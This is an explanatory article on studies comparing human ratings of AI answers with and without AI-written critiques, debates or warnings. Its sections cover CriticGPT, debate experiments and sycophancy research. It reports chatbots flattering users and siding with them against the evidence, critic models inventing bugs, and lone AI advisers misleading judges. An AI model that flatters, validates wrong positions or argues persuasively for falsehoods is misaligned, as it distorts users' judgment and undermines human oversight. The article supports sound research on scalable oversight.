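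Lay raters also rated the friend's and therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Yet across nearly 9,000 replies, AI graders had found more endorsement in the friend's. Lay raters may have overlooked the difference, or noticed it and not minded. The trained raters coded behaviours rather than helpfulness, so their judgments don't show which explanation is right. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly.

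Medical comparisons often ask experts and lay people different questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated chatbot answers for qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while ten lay people rated the same answers for trustworthiness and how easy they were to understand and act on. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten patients rated every answer trustworthy, while experts gave the answers an average accuracy score of 4.1, with a standard deviation of 1.0. These ratings don't measure how often the groups disagree, though the patients seem more lenient, because a person can trust an answer that an expert would mark down slightly.

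Raters with different levels of expertise can agree on which answer is better but disagree about what is wrong with it. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* asked beginner, advanced and expert evaluators the same questions about a physician's answers and ChatGPT's in 70 cases of advice about medicines. They preferred the physician's answer in 98.6%, 97.1% and 100% of cases respectively, and reported factual errors in 45.7%, 32.9% and 55.7% of ChatGPT's answers. The expert reported the most errors, but the beginner reported more than the advanced evaluator. The expert also reported the most errors in the physician's answers, 17.1% compared with 5.7% for the beginner, which could mean that the expert noticed more errors or had a lower threshold for calling something wrong.

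Before attributing lay raters' disagreement with experts to error, a researcher should check how often experts disagree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of long AI-written research reports, and two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a lay rater disagreed with an individual expert on 42% of such pairs, that would not be evidence of lay error. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from ten pairs with five judgments each.

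Some disagreement among experts comes from unstated assumptions. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5 favoured code that runs faster on average, while experts may care more about the slowest possible run. Either choice can be right, depending on what the program is for. Telling everyone the program's purpose would show whether they still disagree. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers should study expert disagreement in subjective evaluation rather than remove it as noise.

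To tell errors from tastes, the choice of answers matters more than the number of raters. Suppose historians choose the plain, correct answer about the Constitution more often than lay raters do. This pair can't tell us whether they know the date better or simply like plain answers, but other pairs can:

| Pair of answers | If historians only spot more errors | If historians only like plainness more |
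|---|---|---|
| Warm and wrong, plain and correct | Historians choose plain more often | Historians choose plain more often |
| Warm and correct, plain and wrong | Historians choose warm more often | Historians choose plain more often |
| Equally warm, one wrong | Historians choose the correct answer more often | No difference |
| Both correct, one warmer | No difference | Historians choose plain more often |

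Both explanations may be partly true, so a study needs several kinds of pair. When both answers in a pair are correct, any difference between the groups' choices estimates how far their tastes differ. The researcher can then check whether the groups differ by more than this when one answer contains an error. The correct answers have to be free of any error the experts might notice, since a historian could reject a warm answer because of some other inaccuracy.

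Researchers can also tell lay raters the fact that the experts relied on, and check whether the lay raters switch to the experts' choice more often than deference would explain. For the emotional-support replies, a note might say that a reply accepts one person's account of a quarrel without hearing the other's. A lay rater who reads this and still finds the reply helpful knows about the endorsement, but may doubt that it does any harm.

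## Giving raters AI-written critiques and arguments

A researcher can write a corrective note only after finding out what is wrong with an answer. This is slow when there are thousands of answers, and impossible when nobody available can spot the errors. The researcher can instead give a language model, called the critic, a question and an answer and ask it to find flaws. The rater reads the critic's objections before judging the answer, and the researcher compares this judgment with judgments made without the critique.

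A rater's reversal is harder to interpret after an AI-written critique than after the researcher supplies a known fact. In a critique of the warm answer about the Constitution, pointing out that the document dates from 1787 would correct a mistake, but objecting that the answer flatters a nervous speaker would invite the rater to adopt a standard, much as the scores did in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving game. A critique could also mislead by faulting the plain answer on the grounds that the Constitution only took effect in 1789. That is true but doesn't make 1787 wrong, and a rater unsure of the history might then reject a correct answer.

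A rater's decision to keep the warm answer after reading the critique is also ambiguous. The rater may prefer that answer, or the critic may have missed the error in the date, in which case the rater still doesn't know about it.

### Early tests on summaries and climate answers

In the founding experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked paid raters to write down every objection they could think of to a summary and rate it from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. Each summary covered one aspect of a text of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Some raters worked alone, while others also saw up to eight objections from a model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was, and could adopt any of them with a click.

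On summaries written by the same model, unassisted raters found flaws in 54% of cases and gave an average rating of 5.6, while assisted raters found flaws in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Different people judged each summary in the two conditions, so the result shows a net shift but not whether any individual rater would change their judgment. Raters were also looking for flaws, whereas most RLHF data comes from choosing between answers. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with.

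Nobody knew how many of the summaries were faulty, so the extra flaws could have been imaginary. The critic's training also made it produce an objection even when an answer was perfect. To test whether the help exposed real flaws, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw, and record the flaw. Unassisted raters found the intended flaw 27% of the time, and assisted raters found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true improvement is probably between 4 and 32 points.

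The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each of the raters' objections was valid. The valid share barely changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it, but assisted raters made more objections of both kinds. The average number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Raters rewrote only 15.3% of the objections they adopted from the model.

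The largest increases were in minor flaws and in complaints about what a summary had left out. How much a summary should leave out is partly a matter of taste. The drop in ratings may therefore reflect both errors that raters had missed and a stricter standard they picked up from the critic.

Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues tried a similar method in 2023 on answers about climate change (*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, 2024). Their raters had relevant education and passed an admission test. GPT-4 criticised each answer on eight qualities, including tone, accuracy and completeness, and quoted Wikipedia passages to support its criticisms of the scientific content. To check whether these criticisms exposed real problems, the researchers wrote 30 examples, each with a particular issue. A majority of three raters detected 77% of the issues with assistance and 60% without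 it.

The difference is five examples, 23 compared with 18. Every example contained an issue, so the test could not measure how often the critiques led raters to reject a good answer. Bulian and colleagues warn that a model may convince raters of false issues.

They also found that raters gave higher scores when they considered the assistance unhelpful, and took this as a sign that raters were thinking critically. It is some evidence of that, but raters who already liked an answer might also have been inclined to dismiss criticism of it.

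They also tested raters who had worked with critiques in earlier tasks but had none for the current one. These raters found fewer issues than raters who had critiques for the current task, but more than raters who had never used any. People seem to learn from critiques what to look for, so a researcher who wants naive judgments from a control group should recruit people who have never seen the assistance.

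### Bugs caught and bugs invented

OpenAI later applied the method to computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to write critiques that contractors rated highly. To get code with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

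Other contractors reviewed the altered code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers. On code with natural errors, contractors who didn't know the source of each critique preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

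However, the models also reported many more bugs that did not exist, along with trivial complaints. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT but still much more than people. McAleese and colleagues found that the two tendencies rise together, because a longer list of objections is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an imaginary one. They could adjust the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and selecting the one with the highest total:

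total = reward model's score for the critique + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect human feedback at each setting and train a model on each set, which they considered too expensive.

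They also gave CriticGPT's comments to human reviewers, who could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and substantially more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews but more than the unassisted ones, so the reviewers filtered out only some of the false objections. Reviewers often deleted comments and less often added new ones. This suggests that they mainly edited the critic's list, which would make them less likely to notice a bug it omitted.

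McAleese and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to comparing naive and informed judgments. They used CriticGPT to critique a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a possible problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

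The 6% is a useful baseline because it measures how often a second opinion differs without any help. But the 18-point gap does not isolate the effect of reading a critique, because the critic also chose which answers to send for review. Suppose it flagged a quarter of the answers, including every answer that an unassisted second rater would have marked down. Raters would then mark down 24% of the flagged answers even without seeing the critiques. A researcher could measure the critiques' effect by sending all the flagged answers to new raters and showing the critiques to a random half of those raters.

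Judging by the other 76%, reviewers evidently did not accept every objection, although some of the objections in that group may have been correct but minor. Nobody had independently established which "flawless" answers were really faulty, so reviewers may have accepted some false objections among the 24% and rejected some true ones among the rest.

### One adviser or two

A critic that only looks for flaws gives the rater one side of the case. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI, presents both sides. Two models argue for opposing answers and try to expose each other's errors, and a judge decides between them. The method relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.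 The judge can question the adviser but hears no opponent.

Early results with human judges were discouraging. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates of one or two turns did not improve judges' performance on QuALITY's reading questions. This result is also relevant to written critiques because, as Bulian and colleagues point out, a critique can be seen as a one-turn debate in which the answer serves as its own argument and the critic replies once.

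Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited skilled debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, and let them read the story behind each question. The judges saw only the arguments and short, verified quotations from the story. They chose the correct answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consulting a single human adviser (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%, not a significant difference.

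Judges were no more accurate when GPT-4 debated than when it advised alone, partly because its solo arguments for wrong answers were unconvincing. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one, perhaps because they could rule out an answer once they noticed GPT-4 making false claims for it. One-sided advice therefore seems more dangerous when the adviser is more persuasive.

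The causes of the judges' mistakes support the same conclusion. In 52% of the wrongly judged consultations with human advisers, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence that a more skilled debater could have supplied.

Michael and colleagues also scored how well the judges' confidence matched the truth:

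score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who declares the answers equally likely and stops at once scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates between people but −1.24 after consulting a human adviser. Judges with an adviser picked the right answer three times out of four, yet they would have scored higher by calling the answers equally likely at the start. Their scores were low because the sessions were long and because a judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer loses more than 6 points.

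In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with AI debaters. Each time, the debaters produced 16 candidate arguments and used the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. Human judges who could not read the story were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% after a debate. The adviser helped even though it argued for the wrong answer half the time, presumably because judges learned something about the story from its verified quotations. In separate tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters increased the judges' accuracy, but a more persuasive lone adviser reduced it.

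Judges in these reading experiments had little reason to favour either answer at first. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Raters of ordinary chatbot answers often already have beliefs about the subject, which may be wrong.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Their accuracy on factual claims rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but changed from 61.4% to 60.0% after one-sided advice. Among judges with mainstream views, one-sided advice lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, so the adviser talked them out of correct beliefs more often than it corrected wrong ones.

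Carro and colleagues counted these changes in both directions. They asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology, such as whether the first exascale computer already existed. Each person then read a debate or questioned a single adviser and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| | One-sided advice (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
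|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then right | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Right at first, then wrong | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Accuracy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 57.4 → 73.4 | 58.2 → 67.9 |

Measured only by corrected mistakes, one adviser worked at least as well as a debate. But it also introduced slightly more errors than it removed, and it made judges much more confident. One would expect this if judges tended to believe whichever side they heard.

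The final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. The debate group also started with more wrong answers, so it had more room to improve. The difference in the share of correct answers lost, 44% compared with 11%, is clearer, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 51 points. Carro and colleagues had no group that answered twice without hearing any arguments, so some people in both groups may have switched answers for no particular reason. They also wrote the statements themselves, without expert verification.

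Among people who began with a false general belief about the technology, the share who chose the true statement rose from 20% to 44% after debate, so most still chose wrongly. Across the debate experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Keeping only those confident verdicts would discard more than 70% of the data.

Further discussion among the human judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards, although their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Combining the votes of three people who had read the same debate, weighted by confidence, worked better. Accuracy by this method rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

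Judges in all of these debate experiments were asked for the correct answer, so the results measure mistakes rather than preferences. If a debate over the warm and plain answers about the Constitution revealed the correct date, the judge would still have to decide how much kindness mattered. A debater defending the warm answer would presumably argue that it matters a great deal, and the judge's final choice could reflect that argument more than any preference the judge held beforehand.

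### How assistance creates new errors

Raters can accept a false objection because they lack the knowledge to refute it, which is often why they needed help. They can also trust a helper because it sounds confident. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants seem to have done this, since they were more confident than their accuracy justified. In both cases the rater ends up with a false belief, so the assisted judgment is no better informed than the original one about the fact that matters.

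Raters may also mark an answer down just because somebody criticised it. A list of eight complaints looks damning even if each is trivial, and a rater may assume that a good answer would have attracted fewer. Saunders and colleagues' assisted raters could have lowered their scores partly for this reason, since they were always shown objections. We can't tell whether they did, because the experiment included no summaries known to be perfect.

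A critic can also cause errors by leaving things out. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could recognize a poor answer with how well they could explain what was wrong with it. The ability to explain showed no clear sign of catching up as the models improved, and the researchers conclude that even large models may detect flaws that they cannot or do not describe. A rater who reads a critique that omits a serious flaw may assume the answer has none and stop looking.

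Raters who all use the same critique may also all make the same mistake. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a research paper based on a single AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One of the four consulted the paper itself and said the critique could be biased. When the AI checked its own critique, it found no failures.

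A trial this small can't show that the shared critique caused the agreement, but it illustrates why agreement among assisted raters is weak evidence that they are right. Ten people who read the same false objection may all accept it. McAleese and colleagues note that using critics in training may remove some human biases while introducing new and consistent ones. A reward model would learn a consistent bias more easily than the scattered mistakes of unassisted raters. Researchers can reduce the risk by giving different raters critiques from different models, although models trained on similar data may still make some of the same mistakes.

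### Counting errors in both directions

In an invented example, raters judge 100 answers, of which 40 contain a serious flaw and 60 are sound. One group works alone and another reads critiques.

| | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without critiques | 16 of 40 (40%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 24 + 6 = 30 |
| With critiques | 28 of 40 (70%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 12 + 18 = 30 |

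With the critiques, raters reject 70% of flawed answers instead of 40%, but they also reject three times as many sound answers and make exactly as many errors overall as before. Their d′, which measures how well they tell correct answers from wrong ones, is 1.03 without critiques and 1.05 with them. In effect, the critiques have only made raters more suspicious, and an instruction to be stricter might have done the same. A test with only flawed answers would have missed the extra rejections of sound answers and made the critiques look like a great success.

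With the critiques, raters reject an extra 30% of flawed answers but also an extra 20% of sound ones, so the critiques reduce the total number of errors only if more than 40% of the answers are flawed. If 80 of the 100 answers were flawed, the total would fall from 50 to 30. If only 10 were flawed, it would double from 15 to 30. A critic that helped raters with an older model could therefore do harm once the model improves, even though the critic is no worse. The two kinds of error may also differ in importance. For example, a developer might prefer rejecting several sound medical answers to approving one that recommends a dangerous dose.

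To make these counts, researchers need some answers whose quality they have established independently. They can then test each source of error by comparing raters who get a particular kind of help with raters who see the same answer without it.

| Answer | What the rater reads | What a change in verdicts would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Whatever the critic writes when asked for flaws | How many false alarms the critic causes in practice |
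| Sound | An objection that the researcher knows to be false | Raters accept plausible errors or defer to the critic |
| Sound | A true objection to something trivial | Raters mark an answer down because of criticism as such |
| Flawed | A statement that the critic found no problems | Raters stop checking for themselves |

The known-false objection serves the same purpose as the false correction described earlier. Researchers can write two versions of it that make the same claim, one in a confident tone and one in a hesitant tone. If the confident version changes more verdicts, the tone is influencing the raters.

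Another check is to show some raters an objection and others the same objection with the best available defence of the answer. The defence should cancel much of a false objection's effect on the ratings, but little of a true one's. It has to be about as long and as well written as the objection, and the order should vary because raters may favour whichever side they read last. Even a balanced pair of arguments can fail to help raters who cannot tell which side's facts are true. Verified quotations helped with this in the reading experiments, but there may be no text to quote when a user asks about a quarrel with a friend.

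Better detection does not always come with more false alarms. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against a party that has failed to respond. The researchers reported separately how often people rejected invalid cases and how often they accepted valid ones. With assistance, the share of rejected cases that really were invalid rose or held steady on all seven legal requirements, and the share of invalid cases that people rejected rose or held steady on six. People sometimes relied on the assistant too much, but they still caught most of its mistakes.

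The researchers suggest using assistants on tasks where people can verify a proposed answer faster than they could produce one. Some objections to a chatbot's answer meet this condition. For example, if the objection is that the answer misdates the Constitution, a rater can look up the date in seconds. An objection that the answer is too flattering is harder to verify, because a rater can confirm that it contains praise but can't look up how much praise a nervous speaker ought to get.

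## Testing whether a liking for flattering or confident answers survives information

Several experiments show that people rate flattering answers more highly than critical ones. The raters generally didn't know what was wrong with the answers, so their judgments were naive. Researchers have started to give raters information, but mostly as a general warning that a chatbot flatters its users, so raters still have to guess whether a particular answer is wrong.

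### How people rate flattering and confident answers

Much of the evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read either a supportive reply or a critical one that matched the Reddit verdict. In the other experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and unacceptable.

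The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after a supportive reply than after a critical one, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute with a source label (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

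People rated the supportive chatbot about 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that users prefer sycophantic models, but each participant rated only one kind of reply instead of choosing between two. The supportive reply also made people more certain that they had behaved well, and someone who believes this will naturally think that a reply saying so is accurate. The higher quality rating could therefore come from a false belief, enjoyment of the support, or both. In the imagined disputes, the researchers could have separated these two causes by telling a random half of the participants the Reddit verdict before they rated the reply.

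Some of the 9% may reflect a reasonable dislike of unfair accusations, because the critical chatbot had to treat every user as morally in the wrong, even though the conflicts people brought to the live chat were deliberately ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison because they found that people often took neutral replies as implicit support.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. When participants could choose, most preferred the sycophantic chatbot, and they said this was because it made them feel understood rather than because its advice was better. If they described their reasons correctly, learning that the advice was poor might not change their choice.

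People can also fail to notice flattery. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a news account of the work by Cheng and colleagues, reports that participants rated the supportive and critical chatbots as equally objective. The supportive replies rarely said outright that the user was right, and often used neutral, academic language. When a user asked about having spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, one model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

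*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had earlier reported a similar pattern with facts, in which raters sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe it as a study of five assistants, covering answers that match users' views, give in to users' claims about facts, or repeat users' mistakes.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that crowd raters were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers, but more careful raters were not misled. The crowd raters seem to have made a mistake rather than shown a taste for confidence, because they were marking errors, not saying which answer they liked.

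To test whether raters like confidence for its own sake, a researcher could write a confident and a hesitant version of the same false claim, then tell raters that the claim is false. If raters do like confidence itself, the confident version should still score higher. If confidence had only hidden the error, the two versions should get similar ratings, or the confident one might score lower, since a confident falsehood is arguably worse than a hesitant one. The study would also need confident and hesitant versions of true claims, where raters may have good reason to want a clear answer.

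### Accuracy and approval side by side

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how accurate a chatbot was and how much people liked it. They compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three versions given different instructions. The "objective" version had to be respectful, put accuracy before agreement, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. The mildly sycophantic version could raise concerns, but only gently. The strongly sycophantic version had to agree even at the expense of accuracy.

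The researchers measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, and on TruthfulQA, where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. To measure approval, they asked 200 people to each talk with one of the versions about content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The approval columns show how much higher each version scored than the objective one on five-point scales, after statistical adjustment.

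| Version | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | reference | reference |
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The version that was most accurate under pressure was also the least popular. But the ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions got similar ratings, although their accuracy under pressure was 59.6% and 8.7%, respectively. If people simply enjoyed agreement, they should have rated the strongly sycophantic version higher. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small advantage, but there is no sign of a large one.

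Naveed and Fain point out that these ratings can't show that anyone knowingly preferred errors. People rated discussions of policy questions that have no agreed answer, while the accuracy scores came from different conversations without human users. The objective version also differed in both its style and how readily it disagreed, so participants may have disliked either.

The objective version may also have made people less sure of their opinions. Participants lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. The evidence is weaker here, because the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.056). If the effect is real, some of the dissatisfaction could come from having one's views challenged, and correcting the facts wouldn't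 remove that part.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) provides stronger evidence against a general taste for flattery. In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, participants did not prefer a more sycophantic AI. The AI used flattering language and tended to offer reasons that supported people's initial leanings, but its advice still moved people away from those leanings on average. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect. Most experts in a survey had predicted that the advice would move people toward their initial leanings.

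These results are easier to reconcile with those of Cheng and colleagues if people mainly dislike disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated support more highly than condemnation, while Naveed and Fain found no benefit from making an already agreeable chatbot more agreeable. People may want a chatbot that doesn't attack them without wanting one that praises everything they do. But this can't fully explain why most people chose the sycophantic chatbot over the neutral one, unless they experienced neutrality as a kind of rejection.

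### What a general warning changes

In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues suggested that people's preferences might shift once they could see the sycophancy, just as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. They didn't test this directly, but the 2026 version of the paper adds an experiment in which AI-generated replies were labelled as coming from a person for some participants and from an AI for others. People rated the replies labelled as human 0.64 points higher in quality and trusted them more. However, the label made no significant difference to whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship.

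A larger experiment on political messages had a similar result. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports that researchers showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as drug importation. They told some participants that the author was an AI expert system, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the source. The arguments moved support by nearly 10 percentage points, with no meaningful difference between the labels. More than 90% of the people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief can't explain why the labels had so little effect.

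Knowing that an AI wrote a message gives people no particular reason to think that the message is wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a more relevant warning. In the study, 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. One group saw no label. The other three groups each saw a different banner throughout the conversation, stating that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong, or that this behaviour had also harmed people's relationships and well-being.

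The table shows the effects of the banners compared with no label, in standard deviations.

| | AI label only | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Likelihood of using it again | less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
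| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Both flattery warnings had statistically significant effects on trust and future use, but none of the effects on people's views of their own conflict were significant. The strongest warning also lowered ratings of the replies' quality by 0.14 standard deviations. None of the banners changed how much people felt understood, validated and cared for.

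Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI but do not reliably reduce its influence. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than it looks. They decided before the study to count a warning as having no meaningful benefit only if the 95% interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the two flattery warnings include improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so those results are inconclusive by that standard. The estimated fall in this belief, 0.09, is also almost as large as the 0.11 fall in trust in the chatbot's competence, which was statistically significant.

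Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion is better supported if we compare the effect of the warnings with the effect of the flattery itself. The confidence intervals in the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues imply that the sycophantic chatbot raised quality ratings by about 0.33 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by about 0.63. On these figures, the strongest warning would remove roughly two-fifths of the extra quality rating but only about a seventh of the extra certainty. Even with the most favourable value in the interval, it would remove less than a third of the extra certainty. This is a rough comparison across two studies, since Ibrahim and colleagues did not include a chatbot that withheld support.

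The researchers suggest several reasons why the warnings had little effect. Flattery may work through feelings that a warning banner doesn't change, and they cite earlier research in which flattery still affected people who recognised it as insincere. People may also accept that flattery misleads others but doubt that it misleads them. A warning could backfire by giving users a false sense that they understand the system.

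Other forms of instruction may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson helps people resist political persuasion by AI. This may be partly because a lesson can teach people how to examine an argument, whereas a short banner is mostly a warning to be suspicious. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a short AI literacy intervention failed to stop people relying on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

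### Why a warning is different from a correction

Suppose a user has quarrelled with a friend and thinks there is a 60% chance of being in the right. An impartial adviser would side with the user 80% of the time if the user were right and 20% of the time if the user were wrong. If the adviser sides with the user, the chance that the user is right becomes:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

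Suppose the user then learns that the chatbot sides with 90% of people whether they are right or wrong. Its agreement is no evidence of who was right, so the user should go back to being 60% confident that they were. The warning isn't evidence for the friend's side either, so a user who heeds it perfectly can still believe that they were right.

A correction can change the estimate more. If the user was angry because they thought the friend had ignored several messages, and then learns that the friend was in hospital, the estimate might fall from 60% to 20%. The user could still appreciate the chatbot's kindness, but would no longer be relying on a false belief.

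People who still like an answer after a general warning might therefore think that this particular answer is an exception, or find its arguments convincing on their merits. They might also have known already what the warning told them. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the study by Cheng and colleagues, told Stanford that users know that models flatter people but don't realise that the flattery is making them more self-centred. A warning that models flatter people gives such users little new information. If people still like an answer after such a warning, that is weak evidence that they prefer flattery to accuracy.

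In an invented example, three groups of 100 people rate the same flattering, factually wrong answer. Sixty approve it with no extra information, 52 approve it after a warning that the chatbot flatters users, and 20 approve it after learning which claim is false. A researcher who tested only the warning might conclude that 52 people wanted flattery regardless of the truth. The result from the third group suggests that at most about 20 did, and some of those may not have believed the correction.

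Ibrahim and colleagues note that fact-checking labels have reduced people's belief in false content and their willingness to share it. They suggest that flattery is harder to discount because it concerns users' view of themselves. Another likely reason is that a fact-checking label identifies a particular claim as false, whereas a sycophancy warning covers the whole conversation.

After the live chats, both research teams gave participants more specific information. They explained that the experiment had determined whether the chatbot agreed with the user, so its support was not an actual judgment of the user's behaviour. But participants had already submitted their ratings by then. Asking them to rate the chatbot again would have allowed a comparison like the one in the shopping experiment.

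An online experiment with 100 people did reveal correct answers, although it measured trust and use rather than ratings of individual answers. Participants answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half had help from ordinary ChatGPT and half from a sycophantic version designed to agree with them. Everyone had to use the chatbot for one question and could then decide whether to continue. Forty-seven of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version. People with the sycophantic version also reported less trust after the task, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found.

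Half the people in each group learned the correct answer after every question. Among those with the sycophantic chatbot, 16 of the people who never saw the correct answers kept following it, compared with 13 of those who saw them. If each subgroup had 25 people, the difference is 12 percentage points, and the sample is far too small to tell whether revealing the answers mattered. Fifteen of the 16 said the chatbot's responses were neither reliable nor accurate, so continued use was evidently a poor measure of approval.

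The chatbot's flattery in this experiment was exaggerated, which probably made it easy to notice. People answering a quiz may also have less use for emotional support than people describing a quarrel. These differences could explain why sycophancy reduced trust here but raised it in the study by Cheng and colleagues.

### The GPT-4o update

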